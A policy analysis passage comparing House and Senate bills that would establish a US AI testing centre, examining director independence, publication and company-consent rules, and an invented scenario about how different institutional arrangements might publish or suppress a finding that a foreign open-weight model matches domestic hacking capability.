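The Commerce Secretary and the president set the American testing centre's present name and duties and could change them again. Bills in the House and Senate would establish the centre in law.

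Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 18 June with four co-sponsors, one of them a Democrat. The bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Under a House draft from two days earlier, the centre would have had to both measure the risks of AI systems and "ensure continued leadership in the United States" in AI. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) softened the second duty to "support activities to ensure" that leadership.

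Changing the wording of an agency's duties may make little difference. In 1996 Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's duties after a crash killed 110 people. Two decades later the agency still depended on Boeing's expertise and relied heavily on the company's own employees to certify the 737 MAX. Two of those planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

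| | House bill, substitute text | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Director must compare American systems with those of foreign adversaries | No such duty in the section that creates the centre |
| Who is in charge | A director whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | NIST's director |
| Publishing tests | Director may publish evaluations | NIST's director may publish combined results without names |
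| Companies' information | Secret unless the company consents | Secret if the company says so |
| Last recorded step | Committee approved it on 25 June 2026 | Referred to committee on 26 February 2026 |

The House bill gives the centre's director no fixed term and no protection against dismissal. The director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council and the White House science office, which would help if the Commerce Secretary blocked a report but not if the White House did. Publications would go through the same internal review as those of NIST's laboratories, but only as far as the director found this "practicable and appropriate", which is a weaker commitment than a fixed date or required wording.

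The Commerce Secretary would have to send two congressional committees a yearly report that compares American AI systems with those of adversaries and covers new capabilities that threaten national security. The director, however, would not have to publish any particular evaluation.

The consent rule could make the centre's published work more one-sided. An American company that gives the centre early access to a model could stop it from publishing what it learned from the company's information, while the maker of a downloadable Chinese model would have no such veto.

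The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* gives the centre the narrower mission of helping companies and agencies develop voluntary practices for assessing AI. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced it with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, and two others. The section that creates the centre lists 17 functions. These include studying safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, but not comparing countries. But the section doesn't forbid comparison. The centre could still test an open-weight model, and other agencies could judge who was ahead.

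The U.S. Senate bill would put NIST's director in charge of the centre, as NIST's acting head already is, rather than create a separate head. The bill leaves out comparison with rivals, but the sponsors don't seem to have done this because they feared capture. Sen. Young's office (2026) called American leadership in AI critical, and said that the bill reflected both Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the centre.

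The House bill has got further. The House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* records a 29–0 vote in favour, and the committee also told the centre to assess trends in AI that does AI research by itself. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the maximum Congress had allowed for 2026. Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment and expected to settle the figure before the full House considered the bill.

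The Senate bill still appears to be in committee, although that committee passed an earlier version by voice vote in 2024, according to MeriTalk. Neither chamber seems to have voted on its bill by early December 2026. Both bills will lapse if they don't become law before this Congress ends in January.

### If a foreign model drew level

In an invented example, a foreign company releases an open-weight model that solves 61% of the tasks on a held-out hacking test. The best domestic model, which is closed, solves 62%, and the margin of error on the difference is three points. Anyone can now download a tool that hacks about as well as the best domestic model, and the country has no measurable lead in hacking. The first finding is a warning and the second is an embarrassment, so a government might want to publish only one of them. The table shows how three of the arrangements would handle the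 result.

| Arrangement | Who writes the warning | Who writes the comparison | Who could suppress it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate organisations | Risk institute | Comparison office | Each body's superiors, or a president in charge of both |
| Rules fixed in advance | One team | The same team, in agreed wording | Anyone who can suspend the rules or replace the director |
| Joint testing with the foreign country | Both institutes, with separate comments if they disagree | Both institutes | Either government, if publication needs both |

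If the risk institute and the comparison office are separate organisations, the institute could warn hospitals even if the office published nothing. Suppose each body has a 20% chance of having its report blocked. If those chances are independent, the chance that both reports are blocked is 4%. If one official decides for both, that chance could be close to 20%.

But the institute would have to give the comparison office the scores. Without them, the office might rely on public benchmarks and announce that the country was still six months ahead. The government would then have two official documents that seemed to conflict, and ministers could quote the one they preferred.

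Under rules set in advance, the team might have promised to publish within 30 days of the foreign model's release, and to write "no measurable difference" whenever a gap was smaller than the margin of error. A minister could still claim a national lead in a speech, but could not put that claim in the report. If no report appeared by day 30, outsiders would know that something had gone wrong. An official who wanted to block publication could say that the details would help attackers, so the rules would need to require the team to publish the scores even if the methods stayed secret.

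The agreed sentence could also mislead readers. Suppose a domestic company had an unreleased model that solved 80% of the tasks, and the rules covered only released models. The warning to hospitals would still be right, because the unreleased model wouldn't make the foreign one less dangerous. But a reader who took "no measurable difference" as a judgment about the two countries would be wrong.

Joint testing would give the two governments opposite reasons to interfere. The foreign government would welcome the tie but might want to leave out that users can easily remove the model's safeguards. The home government would want to include the weak safeguards and leave out the tie. Each might insist on including what the other wanted to hide, so that the report contained both findings. Or they might agree to leave both out.

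The two institutes could prevent that trade by agreeing beforehand that either may publish all the scores on its own. Both could run the foreign model on their own computers, but the foreign institute would need permission to test the domestic company's closed model. If the company refused, only the home institute could supply the 62% figure, and the foreign institute could not check it.
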